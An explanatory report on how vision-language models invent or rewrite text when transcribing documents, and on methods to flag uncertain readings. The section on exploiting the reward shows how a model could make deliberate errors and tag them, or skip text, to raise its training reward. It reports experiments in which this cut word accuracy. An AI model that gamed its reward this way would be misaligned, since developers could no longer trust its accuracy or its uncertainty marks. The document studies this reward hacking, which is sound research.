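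Suppose readers catch the older software's wrong words at Shafto's rate for misspellings, 76%, and a VLM's at the rate for errors of meaning, 39%. At the median word error rates in the Uruguayan archive, Tesseract gets about 30 words in 100 wrong, and 7 would remain after checking. Qwen 3.6 in reasoning mode gets 5 wrong, and 3 would remain. On the old English books, the VLM starts with fewer errors than TrOCR but would end with more. Its word error rate would fall from 2.5% to 1.5% after checking, while TrOCR's would fall from 3.9% to 0.9%.

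Under these assumptions, a checked VLM transcription contains fewer mistakes than a checked transcription from the older software only if the VLM makes fewer than about two fifths as many errors. The assumptions are unfavorable to the VLM. Vesalainen and colleagues found that 82% of its errors involved only one or two characters, and many of those would look like misspellings. They think the lower error rates of VLMs may outweigh the risk even for demanding editorial work, if editors understand and monitor that risk.

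## Getting models to mark what they cannot read

Reviewers catch more errors when they know where to look, so a VLM could help them by marking its guesses. This is possible only if the model has usable information about which readings are guesses and developers can extract it.

Precision and recall measure how good such marks are. Suppose a transcription has 20 wrong words, and the software marks 16 words, of which 12 are wrong. Its precision is 12 ÷ 16, or 75%, and its recall is 12 ÷ 20, or 60%. The F1 score combines them:

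F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Here it is 67%. The eight unmarked errors are the dangerous ones, because a reviewer who relies on the marks won't check them.

### Asking the model

The simplest method is to tell the model to admit doubt, although some models in the Uruguayan study invented words despite such an instruction. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025) tested this and other methods on two fairly small open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma 3 12B. The models answered questions about text in documents, charts, street scenes and videos, and each method either accepted or withheld each answer. The main score, abstention accuracy, is roughly the share of these decisions that were right. For Qwen, withholding every answer would have scored about 55%.

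When prompted to answer "I don't know" if uncertain, Qwen scored 42.7% on average and Gemma 50.4%. A model that never declined to answer would get exactly Qwen's results. When asked to rate their own answers from 1 to 5, Qwen scored 60.4% and Gemma 45.5%.

*Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?* found that asking VLMs to abstain worked on ordinary photographs but failed on specialised images. Larger models may also respond better to this instruction. In *The Art of Saying "Maybe"*, Azad, Hossain, Shanto and colleagues (2026) tested 18 VLMs on general visual tasks and found that the larger ones were consistently better at estimating their own uncertainty.

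### Token probabilities

A model's doubt may show in its token probabilities, which the transcription leaves out. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over the candidates:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

If a blurred digit is equally likely to be a 3 or an 8, the entropy is 1 bit. If one candidate has a 99.8% probability and the other 0.2%, the entropy is about 0.02 bits.

Kaltchenko (2025), in *Entropy Heat-Mapping*, used the entropy of each token to look for errors in GPT-4o's transcriptions of mathematical papers. He moved a fixed-length window along the token sequence and highlighted the stretches where entropy was high, which were meant to expose missing symbols, mismatched braces and garbled prose. The study is a proof of concept on a small, hand-picked set of pages.

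Entropy can miss the errors that the language prior causes. In the earlier example of a blurred sign, the odds were 500 to 1 for "MOTEL" even though the pixels fitted "MMOTEL" better. A model with those odds would write the wrong word at an entropy of 0.02 bits, which is too low for any sensible threshold to flag.

Entropy also produces false alarms. According to *Reading or Reasoning?*, even advanced OCR models often have about ten times as much entropy in formulas and tables as in plain text. Some of this may come from notation, since LaTeX, the usual markup for mathematics, has several ways to write the same fraction. A model could have no uncertainty about any symbol and still split its probability among those versions. A single entropy threshold for the whole page would then flag much of a table and very little of the text around it.

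Yao and colleagues used a simpler score, the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the answer. Its abstention accuracy was 66.9% for Qwen and 66.0% for Gemma, well above that of asking the models to say "I don't know". But an average can hide one doubtful digit. If nine tokens each have a probability of 99% and the tenth has 50%, the geometric mean is 92%, but the whole answer has only a 46% chance of being right. For amounts and reference numbers, the lowest token probability in the answer would be a better warning.

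Developers can also correct probabilities that are generally too high. *On Calibration of Scene Text Recognition Models* found that software for reading signs tended to be overconfident. One remedy, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. With two candidates and a constant of 2, a probability of 95% becomes 81%. The study adapted this method to text and got better results from calibrating whole words than single characters. Scaling makes the probabilities more realistic, but when the model is choosing between two readings, it never changes which one is more probable.

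### Agreement between models

Different VLMs wrote different words for the same illegible patch in the Uruguayan archive, so disagreement between models can show that a reading is a guess. *Consensus Entropy* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure of disagreement that needs only the finished transcriptions, so it also works with commercial models whose internal numbers are private.

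Several models read the same image, and the software compares every pair of outputs. For OCR it uses edit distance, because a comparison by meaning might treat 48.60 and 43.60 as nearly the same. It then averages each model's distance from the others and gives more weight to the models closest to the consensus.

Suppose two models read 48.60 and a third reads 43.60. The third reading differs from the other two in one character out of five. If we use plain edit distance for simplicity, the average distance to the other readings is 0.1 for each of the first two models and 0.2 for the third. Each model's weight is proportional to 1 divided by its average distance, so the weights are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. At the disputed digit, the 8 has a total weight of 0.8 and the 3 has 0.2, so the combined output is 48.60. If the overall disagreement exceeds a threshold, the software sends the image and all the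 readings to a stronger VLM.

On OCRBench, this sent 7.3% of the items to the stronger model and scored 907 out of 1,000, compared with 902 for the combined output alone. OCRBench v2, a larger successor, provides better evidence that disagreement identifies errors. With GPT-4o as the stronger model, rereading the 15% of items with the most disagreement raised accuracy by 3.8 points, and rereading 91% raised it by 8.8. If disagreement were unrelated to errors, rereading the first 15% would have raised accuracy by only about 1.4 points.

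### How people graded the pages

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether disagreement could predict how a person would grade a page. *OCR-Quality* (Zhang, 2025) describes the test set of 1,000 PDF pages from textbooks, e-books, academic papers and other sources, mainly in Chinese and English. Qwen2.5-VL-72B transcribed the pages and was told not to add or change anything. An annotator saw each page beside its transcription and rated 507 excellent, 305 good, 84 fair and 104 poor.

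The alternative was to show a VLM the image and the transcription and ask it for a score. The table compares the two methods' F1 scores for identifying the pages in each grade, with Qwen2-VL-72B as either the judge or the second reader.

| Human grade | VLM as judge | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 72.3 | 66.1 |
| Good | 23.0 | 40.1 |
| Fair | 11.4 | 28.5 |
| Poor | 52.8 | 69.6 |
| Average | 39.8 | 51.0 |

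Disagreement was better at finding flawed pages and worse at recognising excellent ones. The average gives each grade equal weight, although half the pages were excellent. Weighting the grades by number of pages shrinks the lead from 11 points to about 5. Even with an F1 of 70 for the poor pages, the method missed some of them or confused them with better ones.

These grades are a loose standard for fabricated text. A page is "good" if its small mistakes, such as punctuation and spacing, do not affect understanding. A transcription with one invented surname can still be easy to understand, and the annotator may not have noticed the name. Only one person graded each page, so agreement between annotators was not measured. Reviewers can also use a page grade to decide which scans to open, but not which words to check.

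For some uses, a decision about the whole transcription is enough. In *From Plausibility to Verifiability*, Gong, Zuo and colleagues (2026) leave the VLM unchanged and treat OCR as a choice between accepting its output and abstaining, because rare but severe errors persist even when benchmark accuracy is high.

### Errors that models share

Comparing several models' readings exposes a guess only if the models guess differently. If a blurred digit is equally likely to be a 3 or an 8, three models that guess independently will all write the same digit a quarter of the time, and half of those unanimous readings will be wrong. A fully covered digit is easier to catch, because three independent guesses among ten digits will all match only 1% of the time.

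Rewriting is the worst case, because every model that changes "prbolem" to "problem" writes the same word. Lee and colleagues found several VLMs that restored scrambled words, so an archive could combine three of them and get unanimous agreement on a spelling that isn't on the page. Adding an OCR pipeline such as Tesseract would usually expose the change, but on a poor scan it would also disagree about many words that the VLMs had read correctly.

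### Answers that conflict with the transcription

A single model can also give conflicting readings of the same text. Suppose a user asks for the total on an invoice and gets 48.60, then asks for a transcription of the same line and gets 43.60. At least one of these is wrong, and the user can tell without knowing the true total.

In *Is Cognition Consistent with Perception?*, Shao, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured how often a model's answers about a document match the text it recognises there. GPT-4o was consistent in 75.26% of cases. They attribute the conflicts to different kinds of annotation noise in the training data. Fine-tuning for consistency reduced the conflicts in every model they tested and improved both the answers and the transcriptions.

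This comparison can warn of errors with only one more request to the same model. But about a quarter of GPT-4o's answers would have needed checking, and some of those would have been right, with the mistake in the transcription. Matching outputs may still both be wrong, because they come from the same encoder and language prior. Training for consistency could make this check less useful, since a fine-tuned model might give the same wrong total both times and leave the user without a warning.

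### Probes on internal states

Yao and colleagues suspected that a model's intermediate layers show its uncertainty more clearly than its final probabilities do. For each layer, they averaged the activations over all the tokens of an answer and trained a probe, or small network, to predict from that average whether the answer was right. They trained the probes on 60% of each dataset, used another 20% to select the five best layers, and had those layers' probes vote on the remaining 20%.

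The probes had an average abstention accuracy of 75.0% for Qwen and 72.7% for Gemma, compared with 66.9% and 66.0% for token probabilities. On three of the four datasets, the signal was strongest in the middle layers, around layers 15 to 20 in Qwen, and weaker near the output. This supports the idea that the model contains some information about likely errors that is less accessible in its final probabilities.

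The probes' advantage over the best alternative is smaller. The abstract reports an improvement of 7.6%, but in the published averages the probes lead by 2.8 points for Qwen and 1.3 for Gemma. The best alternative for Qwen was a copy of the model fine-tuned to judge answers, and for Gemma it was agreement among five answers from the same model.

The comparison also has a flaw that makes such small differences hard to trust. Yao and colleagues report a second score, effective reliability, which is the average over all questions when a correct answer counts as 1, a wrong answer as −1 and a withheld answer as 0. Subtracting this score from abstention accuracy gives the share of the model's original answers that were wrong, which should be the same for every method applied to the same answers. On SEED-Bench-2-Plus, a set of questions about charts, maps and web pages, that share is 50% for Qwen's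 token probabilities and 42% for the probes, so the two methods were apparently applied to different sets of answers.

A probe may also learn which questions are usually hard without detecting doubt about particular letters. If a model gets most questions about dense maps wrong, a probe can score well by recognising dense maps. Results on new datasets suggest this partly explains probes' scores. A Qwen probe trained on SEED-Bench-2-Plus averaged 53.7% on the other three datasets, compared with 68.0% for agreement among repeated answers. Training on the more varied OCRBench v2 raised the probe's average on unfamiliar data to 66.8%, above the 63.1% for agreement among repeated answers.

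Yao and colleagues also tested probes on images with white boxes over the text or added noise, on questions about text that did not exist, and on answers that began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure". The probes averaged 82.5% without having trained on any of these cases. That score is less impressive if nearly all the answers were wrong, because a probe that withheld every answer would also score well. Asking the same questions about intact and damaged copies of each image would be more informative, because it would show whether the probe changes its decision only when the damage removes the answer.

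An organisation can use such probes only with a model whose activations it can access. They also produce one score for a whole answer, which suits a question about one invoice total but not the transcription of a full page.

### Training a model to tag its doubts

The model from Guan and colleagues tags uncertain text within the transcription. It keeps its guesses so that a reader can still search or correct them, whereas the model trained for KIE-HVQA leaves gaps.

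Ordinary fine-tuning is poorly suited to this task because it scores each token separately. It can heavily penalize a transcription whose tags are useful but in slightly different places from the example's. Reinforcement learning can score the transcription as a whole, but a model that has never used the tags will rarely produce them by chance. When Guan and colleagues used reinforcement learning without preparing the model first, the F1 score for tags was only 0.009.

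They therefore began with a cold start, a round of fine-tuning on examples made from the model's own errors. They ran Qwen2.5-VL-7B on damaged pages, aligned its output with the true text, and put tags around whatever it got wrong. Where it skipped text, they tagged the nearest word. If the model read "merely enforced" where the page had "rigorously enforced", they kept "merely" in the training example and tagged it.

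The wrong word is kept because the model has to learn to tag words it would write itself. Tags around the correct word would teach it to tag a reading it hadn't produced. But examples full of errors could make the model read less accurately, so Guan and colleagues mixed in correct transcriptions. The cold start used 48,000 image-text pairs.

The next stage was the same kind of reinforcement learning as in the training for KIE-HVQA, with a different reward. In Paper Notes' summary of the study, it is

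reward = (1 − e) + λ × η × e × F

with a minimum of zero. Here e is the error rate, and F is a score for the tags that gives precision more weight than recall. The constant λ (lambda) controls how much credit the model can recover by tagging its errors. The factor η (eta) is normally 1 and falls to ½ when the transcription is much too long or too short.

### How a model could exploit the reward

With perfect tags, F is 1 and the reward becomes 1 − (1 − λ) × e. Guan and colleagues set λ to 0.9, so transcriptions with error rates of 0.1 and 0.2 get rewards of 0.99 and 0.98, and the more accurate one still scores higher. If λ were 1, both would get 1, and the model could make any number of deliberate errors without losing reward as long as it tagged them.

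When tagging is imperfect, a model can even raise its reward by making deliberate errors. For example, if a model gets 10 words wrong on a 100-word page and correctly tags five of them, with no false alarms, F is 0.83 and the reward with λ at 1 is 0.983. If the model then replaces 10 correct words with nonsense and tags them all, it has tagged 15 of its 20 errors. F rises to 0.94 and the reward to 0.988, although the transcription is worse. With λ at 0.9, the same change lowers the reward from 0.975 to 0.969.

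The trick can still work when λ is below 1. With λ at 0.9, if the model had tagged none of its 10 original errors, its reward would be 0.90. Adding 10 tagged pieces of nonsense would raise F to 0.83 and the reward to 0.95. The formula guarantees only that the highest possible reward falls as errors increase. The cold start probably helps too, because a model that already tags its errors fairly well has less to gain from planting more.

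The experiments confirm this danger. When λ increased from 0.9 to 1, the tag F1 rose from 0.685 to 0.811, but word accuracy fell from 0.839 to 0.767. Anyone who compared only the tag scores would choose the model with about 23 errors per 100 words over the one with about 16.

The factor η keeps models from gaming the reward in another way, by skipping text. Missing text counts as tagged if it lies next to a tag, so a model could transcribe half a page perfectly, skip the rest and put one tag at the gap. Its error rate would be 0.5 and its F close to 1, for a reward of about 0.95. Halving the credit for tags reduces this reward to about 0.73. Without η, the trained model began to shorten its output, and its word accuracy fell to 0.782.

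### Results on Blur-OCR

To test the method, Guan and colleagues built Blur-OCR from Project Gutenberg books, with 107,520 training images and 2,048 test images. They damaged the images with noise, blur, low resolution, background textures and covered patches. The table shows word-level results for some of the systems.

| System | Tag F1 | Word accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.039 | 0.734 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.163 | 0.826 |
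| Claude Opus 4 | 0.205 | 0.733 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, marked by entropy | 0.410 | 0.840 |
| Five models, marked by disagreement | 0.491 | 0.826 |
| Trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.638 | 0.798 |
| Trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.685 | 0.839 |

The comparison with entropy is the most informative because both systems use the same 7B model. Training raised the tag score from 0.410 to 0.685 with almost no loss of reading accuracy. Evidently, the model either already held more information about its likely errors than entropy captured, or learned to recognise the kinds of damage that usually cause them. The commercial models in the table date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may mark uncertain readings better.

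The trained model's recall was 0.620, so it left 38% of its errors untagged. Together with the F1 score, this implies a precision of about 0.77. On a 500-word page with the same error rate, the model would make about 80 errors and tag 50 of them, along with about 15 correct words. A reviewer who fixed every tagged error would reduce the error rate from 16% to about 6%.

The 30 untagged errors may be harder to find than they would be in an unmarked transcription, because a reviewer who sees 65 tagged words on a page can easily assume that the rest are correct. In Shafto's proofreading experiment, bold italics marked the planted errors, so her results don't show how people treat unmarked text when the marks are incomplete.

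### Tags on real documents

All the damage in Blur-OCR is artificial, and the test images have the same kinds of damage as the training images. Real damage, such as faded microfilm, worn type or ink showing through from the back of a page, may affect the model differently. The benchmark also mainly tests degraded text. A model that has learned to tag its readings of blurred words may still change "Mooss" to "Moose" on a clear page and leave the change untagged, because nothing about the image looks doubtful.

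False alarms become a bigger problem as transcriptions improve. At the rates above, the model tags about 62% of wrong words and 3.7% of correct ones. Suppose these rates held on cleaner pages with only 2% of words wrong. In 1,000 words, the model would tag 12 of the 20 errors and 36 of the 980 correct words, so three out of four tags would be false alarms. The real share might be lower, since clean pages have less text that is hard to read, but confirming this would require testing on the documents in question.

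How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what an error costs. Checking a word is worthwhile if

chance of error × cost of error > cost of checking

If a check costs 10 cents and a wrong payment costs €50, a clerk should check any amount with more than a 0.2% chance of being wrong. An ordinary word in a searchable text, where an error might cost a cent, would never be worth checking. An organisation can set a different threshold for each use if it has calibrated probabilities, but not if it has only a tag that is either present or absent.

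Guan and colleagues could shift this balance only by retraining the model. When they changed the reward to favour recall, precision fell sharply, tag F1 fell to 0.558 and word accuracy to 0.814. Combining the methods may be more practical. A company could have a person check every tagged word, plus any untagged name or amount that has a low token probability or that a second model reads differently.

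## Consequences in document processing

When neither a tag nor a reviewer catches a fabricated reading, it becomes an ordinary database entry, and later users cannot tell that a model guessed. Journalists documented harm from false text in digitised records in 2025 and 2026, but their reports do not establish that a VLM misread an image. The best evidence about VLMs comes from controlled tests, which show what could go wrong more clearly than how often it does.

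### A patient record and a voter roll

In 2025, a healthy man in his twenties in London was invited to a diabetic eye screening, although he didn't have diabetes. According to *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025), the invitation presumably resulted from a false summary in his medical record. The summary came from Annie, an AI tool that helps British doctors' practices process incoming documents. The man had been to hospital with tonsillitis, but the summary listed type 2 diabetes, probable angina and several medicines with doses. It also attributed the document to a "Health Hospital" at "456 Care Road" in "Health City".

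British rules class Annie as a low-risk medical device, so a clinician must review its output before anyone acts on it. A National Health Service representative told Nolan that a staff member had noticed the mistake but saved the original version instead of the corrected one. When a nurse questioned the diagnosis at a blood test, the patient could tell him it was wrong, which an unconscious patient could not have done.

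Nolan does not say whether Annie read a scan, received digital text or received no document. The placeholder-like address resembles the answers that models in the *MIRAGE* study gave about images they never received, so Annie may have received no document, but this is only a guess.

In a much larger case, India's Election Commission began revising the voter rolls of 12 states in late 2025. Voters could stay on the roll without showing documents if they or a relative appeared on a list from about 20 years earlier. The commission digitised the old lists and used software to compare them with what voters had declared. The software flagged 13.1 million voters in West Bengal, 17% of the state's electorate, and 23.5 million in Madhya Pradesh, or 41%, according to The Reporters' Collective, a group of investigative journalists. A senior election official told the group that nobody had tested the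 quality of the digitisation and that he did not know whether it was 95% or 60% accurate.

Some of the errors were in names. *In West Bengal, Errors, Opacity & A Skew Against Muslim Voters* (Upadhaya, 2026) describes a man who had helped run elections for nearly a decade. The database had changed the Bengali word "pita" (father) to "pata" and added it to his name, followed by his father's name. Elsewhere, Santu Das became "Sabji Das" and Abdul Jabbar became "Ahhh Jabbar". According to National Herald's *SIR row*, the state election office said it had been unable to convert the 2002 rolls completely from PDF, and it told local officials to hold back some of the automatic hearing notices. At the end of February 2026, 6.01 million people in West Bengal were still waiting to learn whether they could vote.

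The number of flagged voters is not a count of reading errors, because the software also flagged people for other reasons, such as an age gap of less than 15 years between parent and child, or more than six voters naming the same ancestor. The Reporters' Collective later found that computers had also put the Bengali records into English before comparing them, so a wrong name could come from either the character recognition or the conversion to English. The state's chief minister blamed AI tools, according to ThePrint's *AI-driven digitisation errors causing widespread hardship during SIR*, but she opposed the revision politically, and the commission had not disclosed its character-recognition software. "Sabji" is a word for vegetables, and a language prior could well replace a name with a common word, while "Ahhh" looks more like ordinary garbling. Either kind of error would do the same damage,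 because the commission used text of unknown accuracy to question people's right to vote and left them to prove it wrong.

### Two errors from before VLMs

In July 2013, the German computer scientist David Kriesel scanned a construction plan on a Xerox copier with text recognition switched off. On the copy, one room was labelled as about 22 square metres, while a much larger room next to it was labelled as 14. In *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*, he explains that the copier saved space by cutting the page into small image segments, grouping those that looked alike and storing only one from each group. When it grouped a 6 with an 8, a clean 8 could appear where the page had a 6. The bug was eight years old and affected hundreds of thousands of machines. Xerox began releasing patches in August 2013.

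People noticed these errors only because they conflicted with other information in the documents. The room sizes did not match the drawing, and an 85 in place of a 65 broke the ascending order of a cost table. A swapped digit in an unordered list of prices would have looked normal, and so would a fabricated price.

The Xerox copiers did more damage than a VLM in one respect, because they altered the image itself. If the owner had thrown the paper away, nothing remained to compare with the scan. A VLM leaves the scan intact, so an archive that keeps the image and links the text to it can still correct a fabricated reading. In March 2015, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security barred JBIG2, the copiers' image format, from archival use. Kriesel points out that JBIG2 also allows lossless storage and that the fault lay in how Xerox used it.

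The nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" shows how far a digitisation error might spread. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, trace it to the scanning of two papers from the 1950s. The software read across two columns and joined "vegetative" in one to "electron" in the other. The phrase reappeared in Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, probably through a translation error, since the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. By April 2025 it was in 22 papers.

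Snoswell and colleagues also gave language models snippets of the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense phrase, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The researchers think its most likely source is Common Crawl, a vast collection of web pages used for training.

How much the bad scan contributed is uncertain. The idea that it contributed began as speculation by Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fraudulent papers, according to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*. The translation error could have produced the phrase in the Iranian papers without the scan, and the models' completions don't show which text they learned it from. Expert readers can also find a meaning for a fluent error instead of suspecting it. One journal editor accepted the phrase as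 a short form of "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", and the publisher, Elsevier, defended it before issuing a correction.

### Searchable archives and training data

If a model changes "Pérez" to "Gómez" in a searchable archive, a search for Pérez misses the page and a search for Gómez wrongly returns it. Models can also put false entries in catalogues. In *When Do VLMs Help Arabic Manuscript OCR?*, Farazi, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B for details such as the title, author and date from 16 manuscript pages. With a simple prompt, it filled every field on every page, using chunks of the main text. A catalogue user would take these false entries for the names of real books and authors. When the prompt told it to leave a field empty if the page had no evidence for it, the model gave an author for two pages, a title for one and no dates.

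Many organisations now search their documents with retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages and a language model uses them to answer a question. *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (Sun, wangdexian and colleagues, 2026) ran ten OCR systems on 570 documents, most of them chosen for their difficulty, and passed the text to the same question-answering system. In one contract, someone had crossed out a deadline of 90 days and a penalty of $5,000 and written in 60 days and $2,000. The OCR output kept every character but lost the crossing-out, so the answering model received both sets of terms and attributed the conflict to drafting errors.

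On documents where styling of this kind carries meaning, OCR accuracy was 82.9%, but only 52.8% of the answers were right. On documents with watermarks, OCR accuracy was 80.5%, and 90.2% of the answers were right. Context can repair scattered damage to letters, but it may not show which of two figures is still valid. Compared with a perfect transcription of the styled documents, PaddleOCR-VL's output lowered the share of relevant evidence retrieved by 11 points and answer accuracy by 41 points. The software usually found the right passage and then answered wrongly from it. A fabricated amount would probably have a similar effect, because the rest of the passage would still match the question. But Sun and colleagues mainly measured lost structure and formatting, so their figures do not apply directly to invented words.

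VLM transcriptions also become training text for other models. The first version of olmOCR, which Poznanski, Borchardt and colleagues (2025), in *olmOCR*, built for this purpose, could convert a million PDF pages for $190. Nobody can read that much text, so developers rely on automatic filters. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a corpus of 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918, shows what such tests look for. They flag a word if it has

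- a stray symbol inside it
- a digit joined to a letter
- a capital after a lower-case letter
- four or more letters and no vowel.

A check for corrupted words flagged 1.83% of the words in scanned books and 0.26% of those in a clean transcribed collection. The second figure gives the rate of false alarms, and subtracting it from the first leaves 1.57%, or about 49 million corrupted words.

A VLM transcription with "merely" in place of "rigorously" would pass all four tests. Replacing the Polish OCR text with VLM transcriptions would probably lower the measured corruption, even if the new text were no more faithful.

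Harm to models trained on such text is still mostly hypothetical. A surname invented once among billions of words probably has little influence. Rewriting is more worrying because it pushes many texts towards the same common words and spellings. Gardella and colleagues note that research on the later effects of OCR errors mostly concerns the character errors of older software, and that little is known about the effects of substituted and added words.

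### Cheques with matching amounts

Payment documents often state the same information twice. A cheque gives its amount in figures and in words, and a difference between them can signal fraud or error. In *CARLAR Influence*, Choi, Paul and Singh (2026), from the American bank BNY, tested whether this comparison still works when a VLM reads both amounts. They used 243 cheques from a public dataset, whose labels gave two different amounts for 124 cheques and left one amount blank for the other 119.

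When Choi and colleagues blacked out the figures and left the words visible, GPT-4.1 returned matching amounts for the figures and words on 73.7% of the cheques, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so on 49.0%. No model can read blacked-out figures, so a match almost always means a fabricated reading, unless the model gave zero for both amounts. An automatic comparison of the two amounts would accept these cheques. The models' stated confidence could also stay high, so a rule that sends low-confidence cheques to a clerk would miss many of them.

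These percentages do not describe ordinary cheques, because the black box removed all the evidence for one amount. Choi and colleagues also caution that a match alone does not prove the model copied one amount from the other. In their tests, adding an image of a table with worked examples raised the share of cheques on which Claude got both amounts right by up to 11.5 percentage points, but on the 124 cheques with two known amounts the gain was smaller and not statistically significant. The examples also made GPT-4.1 return matching amounts more often.

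### Ten thousand invoices

A hypothetical example shows what the usual business checks would catch. A company has a VLM extract 12 fields from each of 10,000 invoices, or 120,000 fields in all. If the model fabricates wrong values for 0.5% of them, the database receives 600 false entries. If the errors are independent, about 580 invoices contain at least one. The table assumes that each of the 12 fields has 50 false entries.

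| Fields | False entries | Check | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net amount, tax, total | 150 | Net + tax = total | Catches nearly all, unless the model made the amounts agree |
| Bank account number | 50 | Check digits | Catches nearly all |
| Supplier's name and tax number | 100 | List of approved suppliers | Catches any that match no listed supplier |
| Invoice date, due date | 100 | Due date follows invoice date | Misses most |
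| Invoice number, delivery note number, description, contact name | 200 | None of the above | Misses all |

At best, the checks catch the 300 false entries in the first three rows and a few of the dates.

Check digits are the most dependable of these tests. For an international bank account number (IBAN), software moves the first four characters to the end, turns the letters into numbers and divides the result by 97. A valid number leaves a remainder of 1. Changing a single digit always changes the remainder, and a completely invented number passes about once in 97 attempts. The company should expect to miss at most one of the 50 false account numbers.

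The sum check catches a misread total but not one that the model made up to fit the other amounts, as with the cheques. A supplier list accepts a false name if it belongs to another approved supplier, but comparing the name with the account number on file would catch that. The list also can't distinguish a real new supplier from an invented one, so a person has to look at both.

False dates are harder to catch. If an invoice dated 14 March is due on 13 April, a false date of 19 March still falls before the due date. All five commercial and reasoning systems that *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested on business cheques scored lowest on the date field, with F1 scores between 0.47 and 0.79. The study recommends checking the format and range of every date, which would catch a date in the wrong decade but not one that is five days off. If half of the 600 false entries were dates and the rest were spread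 evenly across the other ten fields, the checks in the first three rows would catch at most 180.

*MADP* (2026) describes a deployed invoice system that checks sums, date order, tax rates and currency codes. When a field passes, the system raises its confidence to near certainty, which is reasonable for check digits but risky for sums. Companies want such systems because they save time. A person takes about 45 seconds to review a flagged invoice and 120 seconds to process one by hand, so processing 10,000 invoices by hand would take about 333 hours, while reviewing every one with the system's help would take 125.

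### Looking for the value on the page

Dates, names and descriptions have no check digits, but software can check whether they appear on the page. In *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026), the first step is to find each extracted value in the source document, preferably near a label such as "Total:". A value that appears nowhere in the source is the strongest sign of a fabricated reading. Scans have no searchable text until a program reads them, and pipeline OCR is better for this than a second reading by the same VLM.

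Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, built a fuller version at the Singapore bank OCBC. For each value, their software checks whether the print is clear and the OCR text agrees, whether the value appears where that field usually does on similar documents, and whether it passes rules such as check digits and sums. A second VLM also reads the field. A statistical model combines these results into a probability that the value is right.

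On invoices and advertising orders, this probability was higher for a correct value than for a wrong one 90% to 99% of the time, compared with 54% to 74% for the signals from the VLM alone. If at most 10% of approved fields could be wrong, the software could approve 49–72% of fields without review, compared with 0.1–7.0% using the VLM's own confidence. Position and legibility contributed most to the score, and the group that included rules and the second VLM contributed about 12%.

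A 10% error rate among approved fields would be far too high for most payments, so the company would have to set a stricter limit and send more fields to reviewers.

### Letting a VLM correct OCR text

Another hybrid gives the VLM both the image and the OCR text and asks it for a corrected transcription. Farazi and colleagues tested this on Arabic documents with Tesseract and two 7-billion-parameter VLMs. The table gives character error rates in per cent, calculated without the small marks that indicate vowels.

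| Material | Tesseract | Best VLM alone | Best VLM correcting Tesseract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean print | 4.7 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| Aged print | 33.1 | 19.2 | 15.5 |
| Mixed documents | 40.2 | 38.7 | 32.7 |
| Manuscripts, mostly in Naskh script | 69.2 | 70.4 | 60.6 |
| Handwriting collected under controlled conditions | 67.3 | 40.9 | 42.1 |
| Manuscripts in Maghribi script | 72.2 | 63.9 | 75.8 |
| Pupils' essays (median) | 77.4 | 49.4 | 86.7 |

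Correction improved results on print and on one set of manuscripts. It made them worse where Tesseract's text was misleading, as with Maghribi, a North African script. The comparison on the essays slightly favors the VLM working alone, because Farazi and colleagues fixed endless repetition only in its output. Even without that fix, the VLM's median was 55.8%, much better than that of the corrected text.

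An experiment on the Naskh manuscripts shows how the harm arises. When the researchers gave the VLM Tesseract's text from a different line, its error rate rose from 60.6% to 81.6%, although it still had the right image. The OCR text adds to the expectations that shape the VLM's reading, and its output partly follows that text even where the image contradicts it. Withholding the image also raised the error rate, to 73.9%, so the VLM was using both the image and the text.

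Averages also hide many failures. On the same manuscripts, correction noticeably improved 36.4% of the lines and made 44.2% worse. The overall error rate still fell because the gains came mainly on longer lines. A text with 60.6% of its characters wrong is still of little use to a reader.

The error rates do not show whether the corrected texts contained more fabricated words. Farazi and colleagues compared the types of error each system made on its own. Omissions made up 48% of Tesseract's errors and hallucinations 0.1%. For Qwen2.5-VL, omissions made up 12% and hallucinations 16%. But they counted an output as a hallucination only if it was more than one and a half times as long as the true text, so the count includes runaway repetition but not a replaced surname.

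One recommendation is to test each method on a small sample of a collection before choosing one. The sample should include lines with unusual names and spellings, because otherwise a lower average error rate could hide an increase in rewriting.

### VLM, pipeline or both

The best argument for VLMs is that OCR pipelines also make harmful errors. A garbled or missing name is as hard to find in a search as a replaced one, and in the Uruguayan archive Tesseract typically made far more errors than the best VLM. A VLM will usually be the better choice for a search tool that opens the original image.

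Pipelines are the better choice when the exact wording matters and the print is good, because they seldom reword the text. They can also record each word's position, so a reviewer can find it on the scan.

Error rates also depend on the kind of document. *DISCO* (Benkirane, Goldwater and colleagues, 2026) found that dedicated OCR products got 9.9% of characters wrong on English handwriting, compared with 15.1% for VLMs with a tailored prompt. The VLMs did much better than the OCR products on multilingual text in photographs. On French medical prescriptions, both got about two thirds of the characters wrong, with no significant difference between them. One of the OCR products was an earlier version of Mistral OCR, which has since invented a table in another test, so these results do not cleanly separate old methods from new ones.

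For payments, comparing two independent readings is safer than asking a VLM to correct the OCR text, because correction produces a single clean transcription that hides where the systems disagreed. Suppose the company with 10,000 invoices also runs pipeline OCR that gets 3% of the fields wrong. If the two systems rarely fail on the same field, they disagree on about 4,200 fields, including nearly all of the 600 fabricated ones. Checking these fields at ten seconds each takes less than 12 hours and catches false dates and contact names that the business rules miss. On poor microfilm, the two systems would disagree too often for this to work, and uncertainty tags may be more practical.

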